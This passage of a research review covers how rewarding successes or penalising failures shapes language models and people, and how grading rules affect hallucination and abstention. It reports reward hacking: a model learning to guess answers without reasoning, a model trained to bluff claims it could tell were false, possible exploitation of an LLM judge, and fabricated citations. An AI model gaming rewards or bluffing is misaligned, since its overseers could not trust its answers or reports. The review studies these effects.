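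Qwen3-8B-Base failed under both correct-only and incorrect-only training, but in different ways. With correct-only training, its answers became shorter until it gave only a final answer, with no reasoning. Its reward fell sharply at first and later recovered. Tang and colleagues call this reward hacking, since the model had learned to guess. Correct-only training allows this because correct guesses earn the full reward and wrong ones are not penalised. With incorrect-only training, the reward fluctuated without steady progress and the model sometimes produced garbled text. Each penalty moves probability away from what the model currently writes, and without rewards to counter this, some of that probability eventually shifted to nonsense.

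Two differences in set-up may explain part of the disagreement, though neither team tested this by varying them. Zhu and colleagues split each batch of answers into four successive updates, while Tang and colleagues split theirs into 16, so by the last update the answers came from a noticeably older version of the model. Penalising outdated answers is riskier than rewarding them. Tang and colleagues also trained for 300 steps, long enough for the late decline that Zhu and colleagues had warned about.

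Across the experiments, entropy fell quickly under correct-only training and stayed higher under incorrect-only training. Tang and colleagues also measured how much of each new answer repeated short sequences of words from earlier right answers ("sharpening") and how much consisted of sequences that had never appeared before ("discovery"). Correct-only training scored highest on sharpening, and incorrect-only training scored highest on discovery. The discovery measure can overstate how much useful new material a model produces, because garbled text also consists largely of new sequences.

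Tang and colleagues then varied the weights on right and wrong answers with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Only the ratio seemed to matter, since doubling the weight on right answers had much the same effect as halving the weight on wrong ones. A heavier weight on right answers made the training reward rise faster but lowered entropy, and a heavier weight on wrong answers did the reverse. A positive-to-negative ratio of 0.5 gave the best validation results. The earlier experiment had given right answers a weight of 0.1, but this series didn't include that value.

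They did compare the 0.1 weighting with DAPO separately. Its average score over five benchmarks was higher by 1.1, 1.2 and 0.8 points on the three models. But for each method they reported the checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks, out of as many as 60. This favours the method whose scores fluctuate most, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

A finer division gave larger gains. Whether rewarding a right answer narrows a policy depends on how likely that answer already was. Entropy rose when Tang and colleagues put more weight on the least likely tokens in right answers or on the most likely tokens in wrong answers. Their method doubles the weight on both groups at the start of training and reduces it to normal over 200 steps. It beat DAPO by 3 to 5 points on the same five benchmarks.

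### Questions without a single right answer

Many uses of language models have no answer key. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer patients' questions from two Chinese medical datasets, one on urology (RJUA) and one covering all specialties (CMD). The reward combined a format check, the answer's overlap in wording with a doctor's reference answer, a second model's estimate of how close the two were in meaning, and a third model's grade for the reasoning. Qwen3-8B wrote four answers to each question, and an answer counted as positive if its reward was at least the average of the four.

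As in mathematics, positive-only training lowered entropy and shortened answers, while negative-only training did the opposite. But the reward rose faster with negative-only training, whereas Tang and colleagues found that it rose more slowly or fell faster. Zeng and colleagues suggest that penalties provide a denser signal, which drives the model away from bad regions sooner. How they divide the answers may also matter. A maths model makes fewer mistakes as it improves, so incorrect-only training has less and less to learn from. When answers are divided by the group average, some still fall below it as the model improves, unless all four score the same.

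Whether the positive-only or the negative-only model scored higher depended on the measure. On CMD, the judging model gave the positive-only model 0.783 and the negative-only model 0.544. On overlap with the reference answer, the positive-only model scored 0.147 and the negative-only model 0.194. The overlap scores measure closeness to a single reference answer, although Zeng and colleagues treat them as signs of diversity. A better test of diversity is how much a model gains when it may submit the best of eight answers. On the urology questions, this raised the overlap score from 0.293 to 0.327 for the positive-only model and from 0.327 to 0.361 for the negative-only model. Both gained 0.034, so on this test the positive-only model had as much useful variety as the negative-only model.

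They also report that the best weight for negative answers is about five times that for positive ones. This held on the urology questions, where two ways of setting a 1:5 ratio both did well. On CMD, however, those two settings had meaning scores of 0.793 and 0.754, and a 1:10 ratio scored higher, at 0.808. Since two runs with the same ratio differed by 0.039, most of the differences between ratios may be noise.

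Zeng and colleagues conclude that no fixed weight suits the whole of training. They set the weight on positive answers to 0.2 times the ratio of current entropy to initial entropy, so it drops to 0.1 when entropy halves and rises to 0.4 when entropy doubles. Training became more stable, and entropy neither collapsed nor exploded. The average test score was 0.664, almost the same as the 0.662 for negative-only training.

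### The case for favouring successes

Much of the case for putting more weight on successes concerns answers generated by earlier versions of the model. Developers like to reuse these answers because generating new ones takes a lot of compute. Rewards and penalties have very different effects when applied to these older answers.

Suppose the stored data contain a wrong answer that the model used to give often but now gives only 1% of the time. Under the log-probability rule, a penalty still lowers the answer's score by 99% of the full step, and the next penalty lowers it by slightly more. If the model were learning from fresh answers, this one would rarely come up and the penalties would stop. In stored data it comes up as often as before, so its score keeps falling long after the model has stopped making the mistake. Because all answers share the same network, other answers can change too.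 Rewarding an old right answer doesn't cause this problem, because the reward's effect fades as the answer approaches certainty.

Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this case by varying the baseline. A lower baseline gives more weight to successes and less to failures. They proved that training on older samples improves the policy if the baseline is below the expected reward, and concluded that such training should emphasise successes, while training on fresh samples can safely use both successes and failures.

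This result differs from the bandit experiments, in which low baselines led to lock-in, because the bandit agent's own narrowing policy chose what it tried next. Stored answers come from a fixed older policy, so their variety doesn't shrink while the new policy learns from them. This protection against lock-in ends when the developer collects the next batch of answers with the narrower model.

Le Roux and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, train on both right and wrong answers but weight them differently. Right answers keep their full weight. The weight of a wrong answer is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older model that produced it, up to a maximum of 1. If a wrong answer's probability has fallen from 20% to 1%, its penalty counts for a twentieth. They also argue that discarding wrong answers wastes the computation used to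 produce them.

A different argument is that learning only from successes is simple and works nearly as well. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong et al., 2025) found that sampling answers, discarding the wrong ones and training on the rest was competitive with GRPO and PPO. Xiong and colleagues concluded that GRPO's main advantage comes from ignoring problems on which every answer is wrong. This makes sense because, when a problem is far too hard for the model, penalising a wrong answer mostly shifts probability to other wrong answers.

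The result is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' findings. With one attempt per problem, their correct-only model was only 2.5 points behind PPO on MATH and had the highest accuracy of all the methods on AIME and AMC23. Most of the loss in accuracy from training on successes appeared only with repeated attempts. A developer whose users see one answer, and who doesn't plan to train the model further, might reasonably accept that loss.

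### New abilities or a narrower range

Yue and colleagues began a wider dispute in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models solved more problems when allowed few attempts at each (small *k*), but the original models overtook them when allowed many (large *k*). Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, without adding new ones.

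Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained for much longer and reported reasoning patterns that the original model didn't produce even under repeated sampling. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Invisible Leash* and *Echo Chamber* as evidence that such training mainly reduces entropy. It also cites *ProRL* and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) as evidence that the training can extend reasoning to new tasks.

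Tang and colleagues suggest that both effects are real, with right answers producing the sharpening and wrong answers producing the discovery. The results of Zhu and colleagues support only part of this. The model they trained only on incorrect answers avoided the loss at large *k*, but on MATH it only matched the untrained model's 96.9%. They say that penalties refine what a model already knows and don't introduce entirely new behaviour. The hidden ability recovered in Qwen3-4B was also already present in the model.

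Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts the original model would solve almost every problem. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. With 256 attempts, the original model has a 2.5% chance of solving it and the trained model is virtually certain to, so training seems to have added a new ability. With 100,000 attempts, both would almost certainly succeed, so training seems only to have sharpened an existing one. For most purposes, a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is too rare to be useful, so it seems more useful to ask which problems became easier or harder, and by how much.

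The narrowing is fairly well established for ordinary training of small models. Orney and colleagues found it again with Qwen3-4B-Base, which did better than its GRPO-trained version when both were given about 32 attempts or more. It is much less certain how far this applies to larger models. All the one-sided experiments above used models with four to eight billion parameters that were from the Qwen family or derived from it, and Qwen models are known for strong mathematical reasoning before any such training. Models that start out weaker may respond worse to penalties, as Qwen3-8B-Base perhaps did. Except in the medical study, the training was on mathematics, where a program can check the single correct result.

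### Scoring answers in groups

Weighting the two halves differently slows the loss of variety, but nothing in the reward then favours a second method of solving a problem over a repetition of the first. Orney and colleagues change the reward itself, so that it goes to groups of answers:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem (eight, in the main experiment).
2. A second language model sorts them into clusters by the strategy they use, ignoring differences in wording.
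3. The algorithm forms every possible group of a fixed size from these answers.
4. Each group's score is its average reward × the number of different strategies in it ÷ the group's size.
5. Each answer's signal is the average score of the groups that contain it, minus the average score of all groups. This signal then replaces the usual one in a standard algorithm such as GRPO.

Suppose the model writes four answers. Two are right and use algebra, one is right and uses geometry, and one is wrong and uses a counting argument. With groups of three and rewards of 1 and 0, there are four groups:

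| Group | Average reward | Strategies ÷ 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both algebra answers, geometry | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Both algebra answers, counting | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| First algebra answer, geometry, counting | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Second algebra answer, geometry, counting | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |

The average score is 0.61. All three groups with the geometry answer score 0.67, so its signal is about +0.06. For each algebra answer, and for the wrong answer, the groups containing it average 0.59, so the signal is −0.02. Only the right answer with an unusual method becomes more likely, whereas GRPO would have rewarded all three right answers equally.

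Multiplying the two factors avoids the need to choose a weight for a diversity bonus. If the designer added such a bonus to the reward, the right weight would change during training. When a model succeeds more than half the time and the bonus can add at most 0.5, a wrong answer always scores below average, however original it is. With the product, an original failure can still get a positive signal from the successes grouped with it. Orney and colleagues want this because a promising method may fail several times before it works.

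They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 maths problems and tested it on six benchmarks. Pass@k rose by up to 20%, and the advantage over GRPO grew with the number of attempts. GRPO with an added diversity bonus lost coverage at large *k* much as plain GRPO did. The group-trained model also did as well or better when it took a majority vote among its own answers, so the extra variety wasn't just noise. Its answers to the same problem diverged earlier in the text, which suggests that they differed in approach and not just in phrasing.

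Under Orney and colleagues' method, the number of different strategies among right answers rose steadily during training, while under GRPO it began to fall after about 200 steps. This comparison is less independent than the others because the same model supplied the training signal and counted the strategies. Orney and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to exploit such a judge, for example by making one method look like two. In a smaller test on equations with infinitely many solutions and on ways to break up a multiplication, GRPO quickly settled on a single strategy, while their method found more than five times as many.

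GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. Objectives like this product can rank a varied policy with a low reward above a less varied one with a higher reward. If the example above had three algebra answers and no geometry answer, the group of three right answers would score 1 × 1/3 = 0.33, while each group with two right answers and the wrong one would score 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. The wrong answer would then get a positive signal and the right ones a negative signal. If a problem has only one workable method, a model that always uses it has an expected score of 0.33 for groups of three, while one that fails a fifth of the time, by a different method, has 0.36.

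GX-Chen and colleagues propose to get varied answers by using several reward functions instead of a measure of diversity. Suppose a problem has two right answers, and training uses two reward functions, each of which gives 1 for a different right answer and 0 for everything else. The model writes two answers, and its score under each function is the higher of the two rewards. A model that always gives the same right answer scores 1 under one function and 0 under the other, for an average of 0.5. A model that picks each right answer half the time has a 75% chance of including the one a given function rewards, so it averages 0.75. Under ordinary training, which averages the reward over single answers, the two models would tie, and chance could determine which right answer the model kept giving.

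They prove that for any number of such reward functions, all equally likely, the best policy spreads its probability evenly over the right answers and gives none to wrong ones, even with only two answers per group. Being different doesn't help a wrong answer, because no reward function favours it. But the designer has to supply the reward functions, and the proof assumes that each one singles out a different right answer. For a maths problem with one known result and an unknown number of routes to it, the designer would first have to decide what those functions should reward.

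## Experiments with language models on guessing and overconfidence

Training that counted only correct answers taught one maths model to guess without reasoning. Training that also counts failures can encourage guessing too, if "I don't know" counts as a failure.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing never earns less than abstaining, even when the model has no chance of being right.

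GRPO passes this incentive on to the model. Suppose the model writes eight responses to a question: one right guess, four wrong guesses and three abstentions. The average reward is 0.125, so the right guess counts as +0.875 and every other response as −0.125, before GRPO's rescaling. Together, the five guesses count as +0.375 and the three abstentions as −0.375, which makes guessing more likely. If every guess is wrong, all eight responses get the same reward and nothing changes, so GRPO does not discourage guessing even on the questions where it is least likely to succeed.

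Now suppose a wrong answer costs *c* points. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns p − c × (1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With a penalty of c = 1 for a wrong answer, guessing earns more reward on average than abstaining if the chance of being right is above 50%. With c = 3, the chance must be above 75%. In the group of eight, a penalty of 1 reverses the update, so the guesses together count as −1.125 and the abstentions as +1.125. A designer can get the same thresholds without a penalty by giving "I don't know" a reward of c ÷ (1 + c).

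### Errors that pretraining causes

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this arithmetic to explain why models still produce *hallucinations*, meaning plausible falsehoods. Their argument about grading comes after a separate argument about pretraining, which involves no reward for answers at all:

1. Pretraining fits a model to the distribution of a large body of text. Assume, generously, that the text contains no errors.
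2. Such a model can also serve as a classifier. Anyone can read off the probability it gives to a statement and call the statement valid if that probability exceeds a threshold.
3. If this classifier often confuses valid statements with errors, the model must also generate errors, at a rate of at least about twice the classifier's error rate.
4. This holds for *calibrated* models, whose probabilities match how often things occur, and pretraining tends to produce calibration.
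5. Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so the classifier must fail on those absent from the text.

The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many others are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this result, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

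The figure is approximate because it leaves out several correction terms. With those terms included, the formal bound for birthdays is only about 8% with a million training examples, even for a perfectly calibrated model, and about 19% with a billion.

The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer what it can from a database and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as a model of text, but a question-answering system doesn't need to imitate how often people state birthdays.

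### Tests that favour guessing

According to the grading argument, later training doesn't remove these errors because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". A model therefore maximises its expected score by always answering. Developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by benchmark scores, so they tend to keep whatever makes a model guess and pass over methods that reduce errors but also lower the share of correct answers.

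Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, shows how much accuracy can hide. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made nearly three times as many errors:

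| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1, the scores are −4 and −51 per hundred questions, so a program that always abstained would beat both.

In the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of grading on four leading models. To reduce errors, they added a simple check in which the model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores per question. The last column gives scores without the check, when the question itself stated the scoring rule.

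| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with check | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's score under the penalty, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the penalty alone worked about as well as the check. These models could evidently distinguish some of their less reliable answers from their more reliable ones, but didn't act on the difference unless the penalty was stated. However, with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

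Kalai and colleagues want ordinary benchmarks to state their penalties this way. They report that the check then helped at every penalty, including zero. But with no penalty, they replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers, so the result at zero doesn't show that abstaining had stopped reducing accuracy.

By early 2026, developers had no common way of reporting abstention. OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5 separated right answers, errors and abstentions. Its specification for model behaviour ranks a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, without assigning scores. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 for a "net score" of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. They cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of using accuracy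 as the headline figure for SimpleQA.

### Objections to the grading argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a language model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and abstaining, so incentives can change the style of its output but can't stop it from generating. This doesn't seem to rule out training a model to abstain, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and a reward can make it more probable whether or not anyone calls that a choice. The objection is right that rewards for abstaining don't supply missing facts.

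Others argue that no change in grading could eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every input. The proof conflicts with the database example only if abstaining counts as failing to match that standard. The practical question is how often models state falsehoods when they could have abstained.

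Invented references are a harder case for the pretraining argument. Published works usually appear in many places, so few should be one-off facts, yet models are notorious for fabricating references. Kalai and colleagues reply that the bound is only a minimum and that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. That is plausible, but it means their best-known formula doesn't explain invented references.

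The weakest premise is that the way benchmarks are scored affects how models behave. Kalai and colleagues trained no models under different grading rules, and OpenAI concedes in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". OpenAI also released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA while most leaderboards still rewarded accuracy, so developers can resist pressure from leaderboards. Experiments that change the training reward give more direct evidence.

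### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence *q*, between 0 and 1, along with each answer. The reward combines correctness with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

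p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so a model scores highest on average when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. Its average score is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. With a 20% chance of being right, a model averages 0.04 by stating 20% confidence and −0.6 by claiming certainty.

Without the correctness term, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score, another standard measure, creates the same problem even with the correctness term. An answer with a 20% chance of being right, stated with 20% confidence, would earn about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The Brier term avoids this because it never subtracts more than 1 point.

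Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence. They trained other copies on 15,000 maths problems. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped by stated confidence. "Other tasks" are five or six question sets outside the training domain.

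| Training | Accuracy, same domain | Calibration error, same domain | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
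| Maths: with Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy in the training domain and greatly improved calibration. Prompting did not achieve the same improvement. When the model trained only on correctness had to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate model trained to predict whether answers were right came much closer, with an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tasks, but this approach requires running two models.

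Ordinary training with the correctness reward damaged calibration less than the usual summary suggests. The untrained model was already badly overconfident, and training reduced its calibration error in the training domain. After training, the error on HotpotQA was 37%, the same as the share of wrong answers, which is what a model would score if it always claimed to be certain. Its confidence also did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Calibration improved only because more answers were right, and on the other tasks, where accuracy rose less or hardly at all, calibration got slightly worse.

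The model still answers every question under this reward, so it makes about as many errors as before. Users have to ignore the low-confidence answers themselves.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Several experiments in 2026 directly rewarded models for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could considerably reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

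A model can also collect reward easily by abstaining. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. With no penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model handled unanswerable ones best, but it refused many answerable questions and its accuracy on those dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 for such refusals gave higher accuracy and fewer false refusals than a penalty of 0.5.

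Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how large the penalty for wrong answers can get before a model stops answering. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that correctly solved 70% of the grade-school maths problems it attempted. By the formula above, answering is worthwhile on average as long as the penalty is below about 2.3. In one run with a penalty of about 2.9, the model kept answering most problems, perhaps because its accuracy improved during training. In two runs with a penalty of about 9.4, it nearly stopped answering.

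That penalty sets the threshold at 90%. A model that averages 70% is probably right more than 90% of the time on many easy problems, so the best policy would still answer those. Abstaining on everything looks like lock-in, because "I don't know" always earns the same reward and a model that no longer answers gets no reward for the answers it could have given.

One way to avoid this is to adjust the reward during training, as *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does for models that search for information. The basic reward for abstaining is 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success, so it is 0.8 on a question with a 20% chance and 0.1 on one with a 90% chance. The method lowers this reward when the model abstains too often and raises it when the model abstains too rarely.

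### Separating the reward from pretraining

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared twelve open models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in pretrained models to 56.7% in models that had undergone *post-training*, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Asking for citations increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the three original pretrained ones. Comparing models before and after post-training can't isolate the effect of the reward.

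This fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced. But post-training also teaches models to follow instructions and sometimes to flatter users, and a model that supplies citations whenever someone asks will invent them when it has none. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be largest where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, but the data didn't show this. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

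Bottman and Oblomkov did change it, though for logic puzzles rather than citations. Their three-billion-parameter model had to say whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. It earned a small, certain reward for saying that the statement followed, even without a valid proof. It earned a larger reward for saying that the statement didn't follow, but only if it also listed everything that did follow and a program accepted the list, which happened 77% of the time at first.

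Before this training, the model correctly identified about 99% of the statements that didn't follow. When an honest attempt was worth on average 80% as much as the false claim, that share dropped to 3% or less. When an honest attempt was worth three times as much as the false claim, the share stayed at 97% or above. The starting model was the same, so pretraining can't explain the difference.

The models that made false claims could still tell true cases from false ones. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activity before training, still ranked a true case above a false one 92–99% of the time after training. However, Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unproved claims, so the experiment shows that a reward can produce bluffing in a model that has the right answer. A model asked for a stranger's birthday is a different case, because it doesn't have the right answer.

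## Experiments with people

Psychologists can't directly observe the rule by which a person learns, so they infer it from the person's choices. They have people choose between the same options many times, then they write down a rule that could have produced those choices and look for the rule's settings that fit them best.

### Two learning rates

The usual rule keeps an estimate, Q, of what each option is worth. If an option gives 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, each result changes the estimate as follows:

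new Q = old Q + α × (result − old Q)

The part in brackets is the *prediction error*. The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the result. With Q at 0.5 and α at 0.3, a success raises Q to 0.65. Researchers let good and bad news count differently by using one rate, α+, after a better-than-expected result and another, α−, after a worse one. A softmax formula then turns the estimates into choice probabilities.

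Suppose the option succeeds with probability *p*. A success raises Q by α+(1 − Q) and a failure lowers it by α−Q, so the average change is

p × α+(1 − Q) − (1 − p) × α−Q

Q stops drifting when this is zero, which happens at

Q = α+p ÷ (α+p + α−(1 − p))

If the two rates are equal, Q settles at *p*, the correct value. With *p* = 0.5, α+ = 0.3 and α− = 0.1, it settles at 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75. Individual results still move the estimate up and down, but more experience does not bring its average back to 0.5.

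With the same rates, the learner's estimate settles at 0.5 for an option that succeeds 25% of the time and at 0.9 for one that succeeds 75% of the time. The learner still ranks them correctly, but its estimates differ by 0.4 while the true success rates differ by 0.5. Setting α− to zero applies success-only reinforcement to estimates, so nothing lowers them. The estimate for any option that ever succeeds then drifts to 1 as the learner keeps trying it, and the learner can no longer tell good options from poor ones.

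### Bad news about one's own choices

Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, had 50 people choose between pairs of abstract symbols. Each symbol paid €0.50 either 25% or 75% of the time and otherwise nothing, and each of the four pairs came up 24 times. Another 35 people did the same task but lost €0.50 when they didn't win. The average fitted learning rates were 0.36 for good news and 0.22 for bad news in the first group, and 0.45 and 0.18 in the second. By the formula, the estimate for an option that pays half the time would settle at about 0.62 with the first group's rates and 0.71 with the second group's.

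These averages combine two groups. For 25 of the first 50 people, a model with one learning rate described their choices better than a model with two, after a penalty for the second rate. The other 25 had average rates of 0.27 for good news and 0.04 for bad, so they barely reacted to bad news. When both symbols paid only 25% of the time, these people chose their favourite 73% of the time, compared with 62% for the first group. They were no worse at finding the better symbol when there was one. They also chose less randomly, which would by itself make people stick to a favourite.

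A person might learn more from good results because they are pleasant, or because they confirm the choice just made. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments designed to separate these explanations, with 20 people and 192 choices per person. One group saw only the result of the symbol they chose, while the other also saw what the rejected symbol would have paid.

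For chosen symbols, the fitted learning rate was again higher after good results than after bad ones. For rejected symbols, it was higher after bad results. The best-fitting model had two rates, one for results that confirmed the choice and one for results that contradicted it.

This makes a choice partly self-justifying, even when people see the results of both options. Suppose two symbols each win half the time, and a person learns at a rate of 0.3 from results that confirm their choice and 0.1 from results that don't. Their estimate for the symbol they keep choosing settles at 0.75, and their estimate for the other settles at 0.25.

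In some pairs, one symbol won 83% of the time and the other 17%, and the two swapped odds after 12 of the 24 trials. A person with learning rates of 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for losses would value the good symbol at about 0.94 by the swap, and it would take six losses in a row to bring that below 0.5. With both rates at 0.3, the value would be about 0.83, and two losses would be enough. As expected, people with a stronger fitted bias made fewer correct choices after the swap, with a correlation of −0.66 in the group that saw only the chosen symbol's result and −0.47 in the group that saw both symbols' results. While the odds stayed the same, more and less biased people did equally well.

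With 20 people, a correlation of −0.47 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.03 to −0.76. The comparison is also partly circular, because the fitted bias and the score come from the same choices. Anyone who keeps pressing the old symbol after the switch will get both a low score and a low fitted learning rate for bad news.

### Mistaken dislikes

People in these tasks always had to pick one of two symbols, so every choice brought a result. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, studied people who could also decline and learn nothing. In their computer game, BeanFest, 88 students saw each of 36 beans, which varied in shape and speckles, three times and decided each time whether to eat it. Some beans always added 10 units of energy and others always took 10 away. Students learned a bean's effect only by eating it.

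In a test afterwards, the students correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. Fazio and colleagues attribute the gap to students learning a bean's value only by eating it, so that those who wrongly thought a bean was bad avoided it and never discovered their mistake. Over the three rounds, students ate progressively fewer bad beans but no more of the good ones. This pattern matches the hot stove effect, in people who started with no opinion about the beans.

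Fazio and colleagues ran a test with 208 more students to see whether the gap between good and bad beans arose because losses are more memorable. About half the students also saw what each bean they refused would have done. The gap disappeared in that group, though it should have remained if losses drew more attention. Answers were about as closely related to the beans' true values in both groups, however, so the extra feedback seems to have evened out the errors between good and bad beans without making them much rarer.

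Encouraging students to eat more beans also narrowed the gap in the test, but didn't eliminate it. Students ate 73% of the beans when good ones gave 10 points and bad ones took away only 2, compared with 63% when good ones gave 2 and bad ones took away 10.

Students in BeanFest also tended to judge beans they had never seen as bad. Missing feedback doesn't explain this, because students who had seen every outcome did it just as much. They apparently gave more weight to a new bean's resemblance to a bad bean than to its resemblance to a good one.

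Full feedback removed the bias for beans, but Palminteri and colleagues found that people discounted unwelcome results they could plainly see. One difference is that a bean's value never changed, so people could learn it from a single look. A rejected symbol that wins once may just have been lucky, so the result is easier to dismiss.

### Whether the asymmetry is real

In BeanFest, the researchers changed the feedback and observed the effect, so the main result doesn't depend on a fitted learning rate. The asymmetry in the experiments with symbols comes from fitted learning rates, and several other habits can produce the same asymmetry in those rates.

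A habit of repeating choices can be mistaken for unequal learning rates. Someone who tends to repeat their last choice regardless of the result will often stay with it after a loss, and a model without a habit term can explain this only by a low α−. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated learners with equal rates and a habit of repeating. Fitting the two-rate model to their choices produced a false asymmetry. Conversely, learners with unequal rates and no habit appeared to have one when the model allowed only for habit. A model that included both distinguished the two kinds of learner.

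They then ran an online experiment with 143 people in each feedback condition. The familiar asymmetry appeared when they fitted the simple model, but disappeared when the model included a habit that builds up over several past choices. It shrank but remained when the habit depended only on the most recent choice. Palminteri and colleagues had shown that their model outperformed a repetition model, but that repetition model used only the most recent choice, so the comparison doesn't answer this criticism.

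A wrong assumption about people's starting expectations can also make an unbiased learner look biased. Most researchers assume that people begin at some fixed value, such as 0.5. Suppose a person really starts at 0.17 and learns at a rate of 0.4 from both success and failure. A first success raises their estimate by 0.33, and a researcher who assumes a start of 0.5 needs a rate of 0.66 to explain that. A first failure lowers the estimate by only 0.07, which looks like a rate of 0.14. The person therefore appears to learn almost five times as fast from success as from failure.

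Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, fitted a separate starting expectation for each person in two experiments of about 30 people. People then learned at a higher rate from bad news than from good news in every condition. This isn't quite a reversal of the earlier findings, because the people playing for gains showed no reliable asymmetry even with the usual fixed starting value. These people may have differed from earlier samples to begin with.

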